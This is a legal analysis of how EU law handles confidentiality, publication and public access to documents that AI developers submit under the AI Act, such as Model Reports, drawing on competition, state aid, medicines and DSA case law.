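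The European Union's July 2026 amendments use a different procedure for AI systems, such as a chatbot built on a model. Article 75d gives the accused company access under a "negotiated disclosure", and the AI Office sets the terms only if the parties disagree. The Commission may adopt detailed rules for this procedure. A developer accused over both its model and its chatbot could therefore face two sets of terms, even if many of the documents were the same.

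### Working through a disputed claim

The owner of a secret has to do much of the work of protecting it. Suppose Hugging Face voluntarily gives the Commission a log of the July attack, and the Commission cites it in preliminary findings against OpenAI. The log contains the names of internal servers, the number of customers whose data was at risk, and a description of a security weakness that Hugging Face has since fixed.

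By supplying the log voluntarily, Hugging Face agrees that the Commission may grant access to it under Article 8. It can still ask the Commission to redact the copy that goes to OpenAI. The procedure for a disputed claim has six steps:

1. The Commission asks Hugging Face to mark the confidential passages and say whose secrets they contain.
2. Hugging Face justifies each claim separately, for every document or part of a document. The Commission can set a deadline for this and for the next step.
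3. It supplies a non-confidential version with clear redactions and a short description of each one. For the customer figure, it might write "between 1,000 and 5,000 customers".
4. If Hugging Face does not respond, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
5. If the Commission rejects a claim, it tells Hugging Face that it intends to disclose the passage. Hugging Face has one week to object.
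6. If Hugging Face objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision that sets a date for disclosure, at least one week after it notifies Hugging Face of the decision.

The server names should stay confidential, since they would help another attacker and would not help OpenAI's defence. The customer figure might be confidential too, and OpenAI can roughly judge the harm from the range. The most likely dispute is over the fixed weakness. Hugging Face could argue that the description reveals how it builds its systems. OpenAI could argue that the weakness explains much of the damage and should reduce its fine.

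The Commission can reject the claim because the description is not a business secret, or because there is "an overriding interest in its disclosure" even if it is one. Recital 4 of the procedural rules indicates that, in a case like this one, the Commission should weigh the accused company's need for the document in its defence against the harm that disclosure would cause whoever submitted it. OpenAI's lawyers can already read the full log, which weakens the argument for giving OpenAI a copy.

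A small company that has never dealt with the Commission could lose protection for its secrets by staying silent. For example, a customer that complained about missing documentation might ignore a deadline because it assumed that stamping every page "confidential" was enough. The word "may" lets the Commission protect an obvious secret anyway, but the customer could not count on officials to recognise which of its figures were commercially valuable. Its silence should not remove protection from another company's secrets or from information whose disclosure would threaten public security.

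Confidentiality disputes could also use up much of the time OpenAI has to answer the findings, which might be only 21 days. A disputed claim that goes through the last two steps can delay disclosure by two weeks, plus the time the Commission needs to write its decision. OpenAI could ask for more time, or the Commission could resolve the main disputes before issuing the findings. To avoid disproportionate delay, the Commission can also give access to redacted documents instead of arranging full access for outside advisers, which is quicker but gives the defence less information.

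### Going to court

Hugging Face could challenge the Commission's decision to disclose the passage before the General Court in Luxembourg. It would have two months to do so under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. The action would not stop the disclosure by itself, so Hugging Face would also have to ask for a suspension under Article 278, possibly within the one week that the procedural rules guarantee. It would need to show that its case was serious and that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm without a suspension. In an emergency, the court's president can order a temporary halt before the Commission has replied.

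The delay before disclosure comes from *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986). A small British company had complained that AKZO, a Dutch chemicals group, was using low prices to drive it out of business. The Commission gave the complainant documents that AKZO considered confidential and told AKZO afterwards. The Court of Justice annulled the decision to hand them over. It held that a complainant may never receive documents containing business secrets, and that the Commission must give the owner a chance to go to court before disclosing disputed material.

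An accused company usually cannot complain in court about access to the Commission's file until it challenges the final decision. In *Cimenteries CBR* (1992), the Court of First Instance refused to hear such complaints from cement companies while the Commission was still investigating. OpenAI would probably have to wait too if the Commission withheld a document from it.

The Court does not automatically cancel a final decision because a company was wrongly denied access to documents. Under *Aalborg Portland* (2004), it disregards any incriminating document the company did not see and checks whether the remaining evidence still proves the infringement. If the missing document was in the company's favour, the company has to show only that it could have been useful to its defence. Under Article 101(5) of the AI Act, the Court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

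### Does the Commission have to publish its decisions?

For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, Article 75d(4) requires the Office to publish decisions that make a company's commitments binding, find an infringement or impose penalties. The Office must name the parties and give the main content of each decision, with regard for confidential information. The articles covered by this duty also include decisions to close a case without finding an infringement, so the Office should publish those too. The duty does not cover decisions to start an investigation.

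For general-purpose models, Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 contain no equivalent requirement to publish decisions, and the July 2026 amendments did not add one. Article 101(4) provides only that the AI Board should receive information about fines "as appropriate". The Treaty requires the Commission to notify the company to which a decision is addressed, but not to publish the decision.

The difference is hard to justify. The Act would require a published decision if OpenAI's chatbot broke the rules, but not if the fault lay in the underlying model, which thousands of other products might use. Legislators added Article 75d when they gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems, and its wording closely follows the Digital Services Act. They may simply not have revisited the older chapter on models.

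But the Commission can still publish its decisions. Article 9(3) of the procedural rules lets it set a deadline for companies to identify secrets in "any part of a Commission decision". This would have little point if only the company that received the decision could ever read it, so the provision implies that the Commission will show some decisions to others. It does not specify which or when. *Bank Austria*, the cartel case that defined professional secrecy, provides firmer support. The court held that EU institutions may generally publish their decisions even where no law requires it, unless another rule, such as professional secrecy, prevents them.

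A company can delay publication for years by disputing the redactions. In 2012 the Commission decided to publish a fuller version of its decision against a cartel of car glass makers. Pilkington, one of the companies it had fined, objected to the release of customer names, product descriptions and other details. The General Court's president suspended publication of part of the disputed material in 2013, and the court did not dismiss Pilkington's case until 2015. During a similar dispute about an AI model, the developer would probably replace the model several times.

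The lack of a duty to publish could matter most for commitments. Under Article 93(3), a provider can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding and end the matter without a fine. If OpenAI made such a commitment to isolate its test environments more strictly, Hugging Face would want to know the terms and the deadline. The Commission could publish them, but the AI Act would not require it to.

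## How does the public right to EU documents apply?

If the Commission does not publish a document, people can still ask for it. Article 15(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 42 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights create a public right of access to the institutions' documents. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001* (2001) sets out who can use this right and when an institution may refuse. A journalist who wants to read a Model Report, or the commitments that ended a case against a developer, would start by requesting it under this regulation.

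### Who may ask, and for what

Every EU citizen has a right of access to EU documents, as does anyone who lives in a Member State and any company with its registered office in one. Institutions may grant access to others but do not have to. The Commission's current handling rules, Decision (EU) 2024/3080 (European Commission, 2024), require applicants to give their name, country of residence and postal address. An American researcher in California would do best to ask a colleague in Berlin to apply, because the colleague has a right of access.

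Applicants do not have to explain why they want a document. Once the Commission releases a document to one person under the regulation, it must give the same access to anyone else who asks. The Commission therefore cannot use this route to give a Model Report to a trusted academic who promises to keep it private. It has to consider what would happen if competitors and attackers read the report too.

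The regulation covers documents that an institution has drawn up or received and that it holds. A "document" is any content, in any medium, that relates to the institution's responsibilities. Model Reports, incident reports and emails from developers qualify. A copy of a model's weights might also qualify, because in *Breyer v Commission* (2015) the General Court defined a document broadly, as saved content that someone can later copy or consult. The exceptions would almost certainly prevent the weights' release. If the AI Office only queries a model through an API, it receives no copy of the model, but its saved record of the answers is a document.

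An applicant must describe the document precisely enough for officials to find it, which is hard for someone who does not know what the AI Office has. The Commission keeps a public register, to which it added 11,274 documents in 2025. But the register will not show whether the AI Office has received a developer's report, because the categories listed in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the application in 2025 of Regulation (EC)* (2026) cover the Commission's own papers, such as proposals, decisions and minutes.

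Requesting a document is also safer than requesting facts, because the Commission refuses requests that would require it to compile information from several documents into a new one. For example, a person can validly request "the Model Report for GPT-6.2", but probably not "every biological weapons score since 2025".

### The exceptions

An institution can refuse access only under one of the exceptions in Article 4 of the regulation.

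| Exception | What it protects | Possible example from a model's file | Can a public interest override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4(1)(a) | Public security, defence, international relations, economic policy | Instructions for getting past a biological weapons filter | No |
| Article 4(1)(b) | Privacy and personal data | A user's conversation in an incident report | No |
| Article 4(2), first indent | Commercial interests, including intellectual property | The proportions of the training data | Yes |
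| Article 4(2), second indent | Court proceedings and legal advice | Legal advice on whether the Act covers internal tests | Yes |
| Article 4(2), third indent | The purpose of inspections, investigations and audits | A developer's replies about an incident | Yes |
| Article 4(3) | The institution's decision-making | A draft assessment of a model's risks | Yes |

Under Article 4(1), the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine one of the listed interests, however useful the document would be to the public. It must still show that the risk is reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. But as the European Ombudsman noted when reviewing the trade papers on the AI Act, institutions have wide discretion in judging harm to the public interests in Article 4(1)(a). The EU courts normally intervene only if the institution made a manifest error, got the facts wrong or failed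 to give adequate reasons.

Public security is therefore the AI Office's strongest ground for withholding the dangerous parts of a Model Report, but it is also tempting to overuse. If the Office withholds a failure rate because it would damage a company's reputation, an applicant can argue that the public interest in knowing it outweighs that damage. If the Office cites public security instead, the applicant cannot make that argument and has to show that the figure would not help an attacker.

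The commercial exception in Article 4(2) covers more than trade secrets, so it could apply to a bad test result. The Commission must still release the result if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but applicants rarely prove one. Wyatt examines this problem in *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*.

The exception for investigations protects the purpose of those investigations. Suppose an applicant asks for the answers that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office in November 2026. The Commission could argue that publishing them would show each company what the other had admitted and let both adjust their accounts. That argument would be harder to make about a Framework that a company submitted a year earlier and that plays no part in any case.

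Article 4(3) sets a higher threshold, because it applies only if disclosure would "seriously undermine" decision-making. While a decision is pending, the exception can cover internal papers and documents from outsiders, including a Model Report the Office is still assessing. After the decision, it covers only opinions for internal use in the institution's deliberations.

General claims that officials need space to think do little to justify refusing access to documents. The case note *CJEU, 29 October 2025, De Capitani v. Council of the European Union* describes how the General Court rejected the Council's generic arguments about sensitive negotiations and required specific reasons backed by evidence. That case concerned legislation, where the standard of openness is highest, so the AI Office would have somewhat more room to refuse access to documents about a particular model.

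If an exception covers only part of a document, the institution must release the rest. It could therefore release a Model Report with the training methods and attack instructions blacked out. An exception lasts only as long as the content justifies it, normally up to 30 years, although the exceptions for commercial interests and privacy can last longer.

Even when a document is classified, officials can refuse access only under one of the exceptions in Article 4. The regulation's special regime for "sensitive documents" covers certain classified papers from EU bodies, governments and international organisations, so it would not cover a developer's own report. It could cover an AI Office evaluation with a high enough classification, in which case only officials with clearance would handle the request.

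### What the developer can do

When someone requests a document that a company wrote, the Commission must consult the company unless it is clear whether the document should be released. The company gets at least five working days to reply. If it does not reply, the Commission decides by itself. The company is not entitled to know who made the request.

A developer can object to the release of a document but cannot veto it. Under the 2024 rules, if the Commission decides to release a document despite an explicit objection, it must tell the company and wait ten working days after the company acknowledges the notice. During that time the company can challenge the decision in the General Court and ask the court's president to suspend the release. Member States have a somewhat stronger position, since the Commission checks only whether their reasons for refusing appear valid at first sight. EU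 Monitor's *Regulation 2001/1049* confirms that they have no veto either.

The Commission consults a document's author, who may not be the company that sent it. If a developer attaches an outside laboratory's test results to its Model Report, the author of the results is the laboratory. Officials can also consult the developer if specific circumstances justify it. The fact that the results described the developer's unreleased model would probably be enough.

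The Commission cannot leave the decision on whether to disclose a document to the company that wrote it. A journalist asked the Commission for the 2023 report in which the social media platform X assessed its own risks under the Digital Services Act. According to Digital Watch's *European Ombudsman criticises Commission over X risk report access*, the Commission refused to assess the report for disclosure, citing X's commercial interests, an ongoing investigation and an independent audit. It later added that it could not itself judge which parts were commercially sensitive. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* reports that the Ombudsman considered this judgment part of the Commission's job under Regulation 1049/2001.

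The case for releasing X's risk report was stronger than the case for releasing a full Model Report, because the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their risk reports eventually and the AI Act has no equivalent rule. But the access-to-documents regulation requires an assessment of what is sensitive in either report. The AI Office would also struggle to argue that it cannot understand Model Reports, since it employs technical specialists to read them.

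### From a request to a judgment

The Commission must reply to a request within 15 working days of registering it, and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. DG Connect, the department that contains the AI Office, replies to requests made to the Office. If the department refuses all or part of a request, the applicant has 15 working days to make a second request, called a confirmatory application. They can also make one if the department misses its deadline. The Commission's Secretariat-General then reviews the request under the same time limits, with the agreement of the Legal Service. If it does not answer in time, its silence legally counts as a refusal.

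After that, the applicant can complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the General Court. A complaint is free and does not require a lawyer, but the Ombudsman cannot order the release of a document. A court action requires a lawyer and must normally begin within two months. Complaining to the Ombudsman does not extend that deadline.

An applicant who wins in court may not get the document immediately. The court can annul a refusal, but the Commission then adopts a new decision and may refuse again for different reasons. In March 2026 the General Court ruled for ClientEarth, an environmental law group, in a dispute over pesticide documents. According to Eccles and Brzeziński (2026), in *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access*, the Commission had refused access in 2021. After a similar delay, a Model Report would be mainly of historical interest.

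### Does Article 78 override the right of access?

Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a general right of access to EU documents, and Article 78 of the AI Act requires confidentiality, but neither refers to the other. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar conflict in *Commission v EnBW* (2014). EnBW, a German energy company, wanted the Commission's file on a cartel that had sold equipment for electricity networks, because it hoped to claim damages. The competition rules restricted who could see the file. The Court found that neither those rules nor Regulation 1049/2001 expressly took priority, so the Commission had to apply each in a way compatible with the other.

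For Article 78, this means that the AI Office cannot reject a request simply by citing its duty of confidentiality. It has to identify an exception in Regulation 1049/2001. Article 78 can help it do so, because the interests the two laws protect overlap:

- Trade secrets and confidential business information normally fall under commercial interests in Article 4(2).
- The effective enforcement of the AI Act corresponds mainly to the protection of inspections, investigations and audits.
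- Public and national security fall under Article 4(1)(a).
- Criminal and administrative proceedings may fall under the exceptions for court proceedings or for investigations.
- Classified information has no exception of its own, so the Office must identify the harm that led to its classification.

The Office must still consider Article 78 when it assesses harm under Regulation 1049/2001. Developers hand over unredacted reports on the understanding that regulators will keep them confidential, and courts consider the regulatory scheme a document comes from when they interpret the exceptions. In *EnBW* itself, the Court accepted that the Commission could presume that releasing documents from a cartel file would cause harm.

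Regulation 1049/2001 and the AI Act conflict most over trade secrets that the public has an overriding interest in seeing, such as a test method that concealed a serious danger. Regulation 1049/2001 would require the Commission to release such a secret. A developer could reply that Article 78 of the AI Act is the newer and more specific rule, and that Article 339 of the Treaty also protects business secrets.

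The developer's argument has several weaknesses. The Union law that Article 78 refers to includes Regulation 1049/2001. Under recital 12 of that regulation, all rules on access to the institutions' documents should conform to it. The right of access also has its own Treaty basis, so Article 339 does not automatically outrank it. The recitals of the Trade Secrets Directive cite Regulation 1049/2001 among the disclosure rules the directive leaves in place.

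The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) is worded less favourably for applicants. Article 9 bans the disclosure of business secrets obtained for proceedings and makes no exception for public requests. But the Commission adopted these rules alone, to implement the AI Act, so it cannot use them to limit a right that Parliament and the Council granted in a separate regulation. A refusal would therefore still have to rest on an exception in Article 4 of that regulation.

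### When does the Commission hold a report?

If the AI Office chose a secure channel that let officials read Model Reports on a developer's own server, it might never possess a copy.

Under the Commission's 2024 rules, a document is "received" when an outside sender has intentionally delivered it. It is "held" if the Commission has registered it in its records system, or if someone created it in an application that the Commission owns and controls, and stored it on a Commission device or cloud service.

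If a developer keeps its report on its own server and gives officials a password, the Commission could argue that the developer has not delivered anything. An applicant could answer that the developer intentionally gave the Commission access to the full text because the Code required it. The applicant's argument fits the purpose of the right better, since otherwise the Office could keep the most important reports from the public by choosing this form of access. But the regulation requires possession, and an official who can read a file but not save it may not possess it. No EU court appears to have decided this point. Officials' notes on the report are easier to request because the Commission creates and stores them.

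If an official downloads the report but never registers it, then on a literal reading of the 2024 rules the Commission does not hold the file, because it is unregistered and the developer created it in its own software. That reading is hard to reconcile with Regulation 1049/2001, which covers documents the Commission has received and possesses, and does not mention registration.

The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with two requests*, from October 2025, rejected a similar Commission practice under its earlier rules. An applicant had asked for three early drafts of a proposed law on construction products. Officials found all three in their team's folders but told the applicant that the Commission did not hold them, because nobody with the right authority had approved them and they did not meet the criteria for registration. The Commission said there had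 been more than 150 drafts and that assessing such papers for release would be unmanageable.

The Ombudsman found maladministration. Officials may search the records system first, but if a request names a specific document, they must also look elsewhere and assess whatever they find. The workload argument is also weak for Model Reports, because there are few frontier developers and each report is a finished document. The Commission's rules require it to register important information that is not short-lived, so an official who left a Model Report unregistered would probably be breaking those rules.

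If the AI Office deletes a report under Article 78(2) before anyone asks for it, there is normally nothing to release. But in *WWF European Policy Programme v Council* (2007), the Court of First Instance held that institutions must, as far as possible, create and keep records of their activities in a predictable and non-arbitrary way. Deleting a report because someone had just requested it would breach that principle. The Commission automatically deletes unregistered emails after six months, so they may disappear sooner than reports.

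When an institution denies having a document, the courts presume that it is telling the truth unless the applicant produces relevant and consistent evidence to the contrary. In *Stevi and The New York Times v Commission*, the General Court of the European Union (2025) found such evidence in interviews with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of Pfizer, which suggested that the two had exchanged the text messages the newspaper requested. The court annulled the Commission's refusal because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it could not find the messages.

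The European Commission's *Statement by the Commission on the decision by the General Court* maintains that the judgment did not question its registration policy. The Ombudsman cites the same judgment as confirmation that officials must search outside the records system. Both positions are defensible, because a policy on what to register need not limit where officials search.

Someone requesting a signatory's Model Report can cite the model's release as evidence that the AI Office should have received at least an interim report. The release does not show that the Office has the Model Documentation, because the Office has that only if it asked for it.

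Two court cases could change the 2024 rules. In March 2025 the transparency group Access Info and two other applicants asked the General Court to annul parts of them. According to Access Info's *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission's new access to documents rules* (2025), the rules unlawfully narrow the meaning of "document" and widen the categories the Commission presumes confidential. Those categories include procedures under the Digital Services Act and "comparable administrative procedures", which could well include AI Act cases. ClientEarth (2025) brought a separate case that September. Both were pending in October 2025, and no judgment appears to have followed. Until there is a judgment, officials will apply the 2024 rules, but applicants can argue in individual cases that Regulation 1049/2001 takes priority.

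### How requests turn out

The European Commission received 6,434 initial requests in 2025, about 360 of them (5.6 percent) at DG Connect. Across all departments, it fully released 28.5 percent of requested documents, partly released 48.7 percent and refused 22.8 percent. Applicants made 697 confirmatory applications, nearly twice as many as in 2021. On review, the Commission granted full access to 19.5 percent of the documents and wider partial access to 46.3 percent, and kept its original answer for the rest. A confirmatory application is therefore often worth making, although people presumably challenge the refusals that look weakest.

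The Commission relied on these exceptions most often, as a share of all the exceptions it applied at each stage:

| Exception | First reply | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 54.6% | 42.8% |
| Commercial interests | 13.9% | 8.9% |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | 8.0% | 21.5% |
| Decision-making | 6.6% | 8.1% |
| Public security | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Court proceedings and legal advice | 2.4% | 10.1% |

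The figures for personal data probably reflect many small redactions, such as the names of junior officials. They are weak evidence about a Model Report, where the main dispute would be over commercial interests, security or an investigation. The share for investigations rises sharply after review, which suggests that the Commission is less willing to concede in those cases.

The Ombudsman closed 104 complaints about access to Commission documents in 2025 and found maladministration in eight. The General Court gave six judgments on the Commission's refusals that year and annulled the decision at least partly in five. Few disputes reach the court, so these judgments do not show that most refusals are unlawful.

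Public requests about general-purpose AI have so far concerned how the rules were made. In September 2025 a lawyer asked for the slides from an AI Office presentation to members of the European Parliament. *AI Act presentation* (Schmalenberger, 2025) shows that DG Connect extended the deadline and then released the slides. In *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, Gorwa asked for responses to a consultation but has not recorded the outcome.

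In December 2025 a researcher made a larger request, asking who had taken part in drafting the Code of Practice and what they had submitted. The correspondence on AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, shows that DG Connect extended its deadline to 29 January 2026 and then missed it. On 10 February DG Connect asked the researcher to specify the purpose of the request and to reduce it to 15 documents.

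The regulation does not require applicants to give a purpose, and it does not limit requests to 15 documents. But it lets officials seek a "fair solution" when a request covers a very large number of documents, and the researcher's request potentially covered about 1,000 feedback forms and hundreds of consultation responses. The researcher offered a narrower list that still went well beyond 15 documents. DG Connect then replied in three messages with 17 attachments in total. A request for a single Model Report would give officials much less reason to negotiate over volume.

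None of these applicants asked for a document that a developer had submitted under the AI Act. No request for a Model Report or a Framework appears to be public, so the AI Office has not yet had to explain which exceptions it would use to withhold one.

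## Would a refusal to release a model report stand up in court?

No EU court appears to have ruled on a request for a document that a company submitted under the AI Act, so any answer has to rely on cases about state aid, cartels, medicines and border technology. Those cases suggest that the Commission would struggle to justify withholding an entire Model Report that it had received as a routine submission. It could probably justify withholding the entire report if it had opened a case against the developer and put the report in the case file.

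The two situations differ in whether the general presumption of confidentiality applies. This presumption lets an institution refuse a whole category of documents without examining each one. If it applies, the applicant has to show why it should not cover the requested document. Otherwise, the AI Office has to read the report, decide which passages fall under an exception to disclosure, and release the rest.

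### Where the presumption comes from

The courts developed these presumptions, which do not appear in Regulation 1049/2001. The leading case on investigation files is *Commission v Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (C-139/07 P). The company, a German glassmaker, had received a bank loan and a partial waiver of a payment. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 29 June 2010*, it asked in March 2002 for every document in the Commission's files on its state aid cases, one of which was still open. The Commission refused without examining each document. The Court of First Instance annulled most of that refusal in 2006, but the Court of Justice upheld the refusal on appeal.

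The Court of Justice reasoned as follows:

1. An institution must normally explain how access to a document could "specifically and effectively" harm a protected interest.
2. It may instead rely on a general presumption for a category of documents if similar considerations apply to all of them.
3. The state aid rules let only the Member State that granted the aid respond to the evidence. Nobody else had a right to consult the file, not even the company that received the money.
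4. If those other parties could get the file through Regulation 1049/2001, they could respond to everything in it, which would change the nature of the procedure.

The presumption therefore depends on the rules for each procedure. A court first asks who may see the file under those rules, then whether a request for public access would let outsiders get around them.

The Court applied the same reasoning to mergers in *Agrofert* and *Odile Jacob* (2012). Lenaerts, then the Court's vice-president, describes a bargain in merger control in his notes *The Principle of Transparency and its Limits*. Companies must give the Commission sensitive information so that it can assess their deal, and in return the law protects that information more strongly. The protection continues after the Commission has decided, because companies would otherwise be less willing to share secrets.

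The Court next considered cartel files in *Commission v EnBW* (C-365/12 P), in which the German energy company wanted evidence for a damages claim. Lexgo's *The Court of Justice allows the Commission to rely on general presumptions* (2014) explains that the cartel rules give third parties other than complainants no right to the Commission's file. The Court held that the Commission could presume that disclosure would harm both its investigation and the companies' commercial interests, whether the companies had volunteered the documents or been compelled to hand them over.

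When the presumption applies, the Commission does not have to release a redacted copy either. But an applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that it does not cover a particular document or by proving an overriding public interest in disclosure. The headnote of the General Court's *Huhtamaki Holding Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) still describes the presumption for state aid files as "not irrebuttable".

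The courts have also limited when a presumption applies. In *ClientEarth v Commission* (C-57/16 P, 2018), the Court of Justice refused to recognise one for the impact assessments behind proposed laws. Lenaerts mentions two further limits from competition cases. The requests in *EnBW* and earlier judgments covered sets of documents, so a request for one specific document may still require an individual examination. And in *MasterCard* (T-516/11), the General Court held that the presumption needs a specific link to an investigation, so it did not cover studies that might only become useful to an investigation later.

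### Test reports on medicines

The closest equivalents to a Model Report may be the safety studies that drug companies file to get their products approved. The Court of Justice decided two cases about such studies on 22 January 2020. In *PTC Therapeutics* (C-175/18 P), the European Medicines Agency planned to release most of a clinical study report on Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In *MSD Animal Health* (C-178/18 P), it planned to release toxicology reports on Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both companies sued to prevent the release and lost.

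They argued that a general presumption should have protected the reports as a whole. The Court answered that an institution may choose whether to rely on a presumption, so the agency was free to examine each report and redact only what needed protection, as it had done. Advocate General Hogan had advised the Court to rule the other way.

In *PTC*, the General Court had gone further and held that no presumption covered clinical study reports. Medicines law does not reserve access for a closed group of parties, and it expressly applies Regulation 1049/2001 to the agency's documents. The Court of Justice did not need to settle that question, because the agency had not relied on a presumption.

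The companies therefore had to prove harm passage by passage. PTC feared that rivals would use its data to get similar drugs approved outside the EU. The Court accepted that misuse of data can harm a company's commercial interests, but a general claim that misuse might happen was not enough. Before the agency decided, the company needed to explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data, and how its release would specifically and foreseeably cause harm.

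If the AI Office wanted to release part of a Model Report, the developer might have only five working days to respond. A letter stating that the whole report was commercially sensitive would probably fail. The developer would do better to identify, for example, a paragraph on training data and explain what a rival could copy from it.

*PTC* and *MSD* are less useful to a journalist whose request the Office has refused, because they show that a regulator may release safety studies, not that it must. Model Reports also differ from drug studies in ways that favour secrecy. Patents and exclusive rights over trial data can protect a drug company after its studies become public, while a training method loses its value as a secret once it is published. A Model Report might also contain information that helps someone build a weapon, unlike a toxicology report on a flea treatment.

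### The dispute over X's risk assessment

A more recent precedent under the Digital Services Act (DSA) comes from the Ombudsman rather than a court. It concerns the journalist's request, described earlier, for X's 2023 risk assessment.

According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, the Commission received the report on 14 September 2023 and the request 12 days later. It refused in November, citing X's commercial interests. In December it opened an investigation into X, and when it issued its final refusal in June 2024, it relied on a general presumption that covered the whole investigation file.

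In that refusal, officials described the purpose of the investigation as ensuring "contestable and fair markets" where "gatekeepers" operate. That is the purpose of a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The mistake suggests that they had adapted a standard text, which is a risk when an institution does not have to examine the document.

The Commission's substantive argument was stronger. In its reply to the recommendation, it compared DSA investigations to competition cases. Its powers are similar in both, only the parties have access to the file, and a duty of professional secrecy covers what companies submit. It also argued that releasing the report before X did would deprive X of its right to publish a redacted version first.

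The Ombudsman accepted that competition files are presumed confidential but considered this case different because the DSA requires the largest platforms to publish their risk assessments. They must do so within three months of receiving their independent audit report, whether or not the Commission is investigating them. A report that a company must publish by law cannot be entirely confidential, and X published a redacted version of its report in November 2024 while the investigation was still open.

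On 7 May, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026) confirmed that the use of a presumption was maladministration. The Commission had rejected the recommendation to assess the report individually. MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026) notes that the Ombudsman's findings are not legally binding, so the Commission did not have to release anything.

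The Commission has meanwhile written its view into its 2024 rules, which presume that both DSA and DMA files are confidential. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* points out that the Commission cited no court ruling for extending the presumption to the two laws.

Those European Commission rules also make the presumption harder to rebut. They allow an applicant to get a listed document only by proving an overriding public interest. They omit the other route that the Court recognised in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau*, which is to show that the presumption does not cover the document. A Commission refusal based on that omission would be vulnerable in court, because an institution's internal rules cannot narrow a right granted by legislation.

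A recent judgment on the Digital Markets Act is somewhat encouraging for the Commission. In *Batchelor v Commission* (T-433/24), a lawyer for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sought internal Commission papers about the company's designation as a gatekeeper. The General Court (2026) held that the Commission had adequately explained why it treated the designation procedure like a competition investigation.

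According to LexisNexis, the court dismissed the action entirely. But the lawyer had requested the Commission's own notes, and ByteDance was challenging the designation in court at the time. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether a court would uphold a refusal to release a model report, which a company writes itself.

### A report filed in the ordinary way

Developers will submit most Model Reports to the AI Office because they are releasing a model, not because anyone suspects them of breaking the law. The Commission would still have a serious argument for presuming such a report confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act protects it, developers submit it without commercial redactions, and the Act has no equivalent of the DSA's duty to publish. Merger control looks similar, since companies also routinely file sensitive information before anyone has accused them of wrongdoing.

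The Commission could also argue that the Code of Practice is voluntary, so a developer whose report was released could leave the Code and make the AI Office demand each fact separately. The Ombudsman doubted that disclosure would damage trust between the Commission and the platforms, but that was because the platforms must cooperate by law.

The applicant's best reply is that no special access rules exist for a routine report. Articles 8 and 9 of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 control access to the file in proceedings that may lead to a fine, so a public request made before the Commission opens such proceedings would not bypass them. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes secrecy to protect particular interests, but it does not make every page confidential. The request would also concern one identifiable document, and *MasterCard* suggests that a document's possible usefulness in a future investigation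 is not enough to justify refusing access.

The contents of a model report also weigh against presuming that disclosure would cause harm, because developers often publish some of the same material when they release a model. The Code also expects signatories to publish a summary of the report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The applicant has the better case, though *Agrofert* makes the outcome far from certain. If a court agreed with the applicant, the Commission could still withhold much of the report, but it would have to justify each redaction.

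The Commission would probably invoke the presumption anyway. In the X case, it argued that risk assessments need protection as soon as it receives them, so that it can decide undisturbed whether to investigate. The journalist also cited two other requests that the Commission had apparently refused on this basis without opening a formal investigation.

### The same report in an opened case

Once the Commission opens proceedings, Regulation 2026/1755 supplies most of what was missing. Under Article 8 of the regulation, only the accused provider gets access to the file, and only after the preliminary findings. The provider's own staff see redacted documents. If a rival could obtain the same documents through a public request, it would learn more than the provider's engineers are allowed to see. This argument is very close to the reasoning in *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* and *EnBW*.

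An applicant could challenge the source of those rules. In the state aid and cartel cases, the main restrictions came from Council regulations, and the DSA itself limits access to the file. For general-purpose models, the detailed restrictions appear only in a regulation that the Commission adopted. In *Nouwen v Council* (T-255/24), which the European Ombudsman quotes, the General Court held that an institution's duties under Regulation 1049/2001 cannot depend on acts it adopts itself.

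That objection probably fails. *Nouwen* concerned political conclusions of the Council, whereas Article 101 of the AI Act required the Commission to write procedural safeguards for these cases. Article 78 also gives the secrecy a basis in legislation. But the Commission's position is still somewhat weaker for models than for AI systems, because the July 2026 amendments put the rules on file access for systems into the Act itself.

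Regulation 2026/1755 therefore supports a presumption for opened cases but does not directly support one for routine reports. It does not rule out a presumption that begins earlier. In *LPN v Commission* (2013), the Court of Justice accepted one for the stage when the Commission is exchanging letters with a Member State but has not yet taken it to court. The Commission could compare that stage to its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, in which it had sent formal questions but not opened proceedings by early December 2026.

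The presumption may apply even to a request for a single document from an investigation file. In a March 2025 reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission maintained that the case law covers such requests and that the document only needs to belong to the file. If the Commission is right, a Model Report could gain this protection as soon as officials add it to an investigation file.

The Commission assesses a request on the facts at the time of its decision, so the presumption can arise while a request is pending, as it did in the X case. Someone who asked for an OpenAI or Anthropic report in early December 2026 could receive a first answer based on commercial interests and a final one based on an investigation.

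The protection could then last for years, because under *EnBW* proceedings end only once the Commission's decision is final, after any court challenge. The 2024 rules let an applicant file a new request when relevant facts have changed, so it would be worth asking again when the case closes. Even then, the Commission could refuse by citing commercial interests, as it can with merger files.

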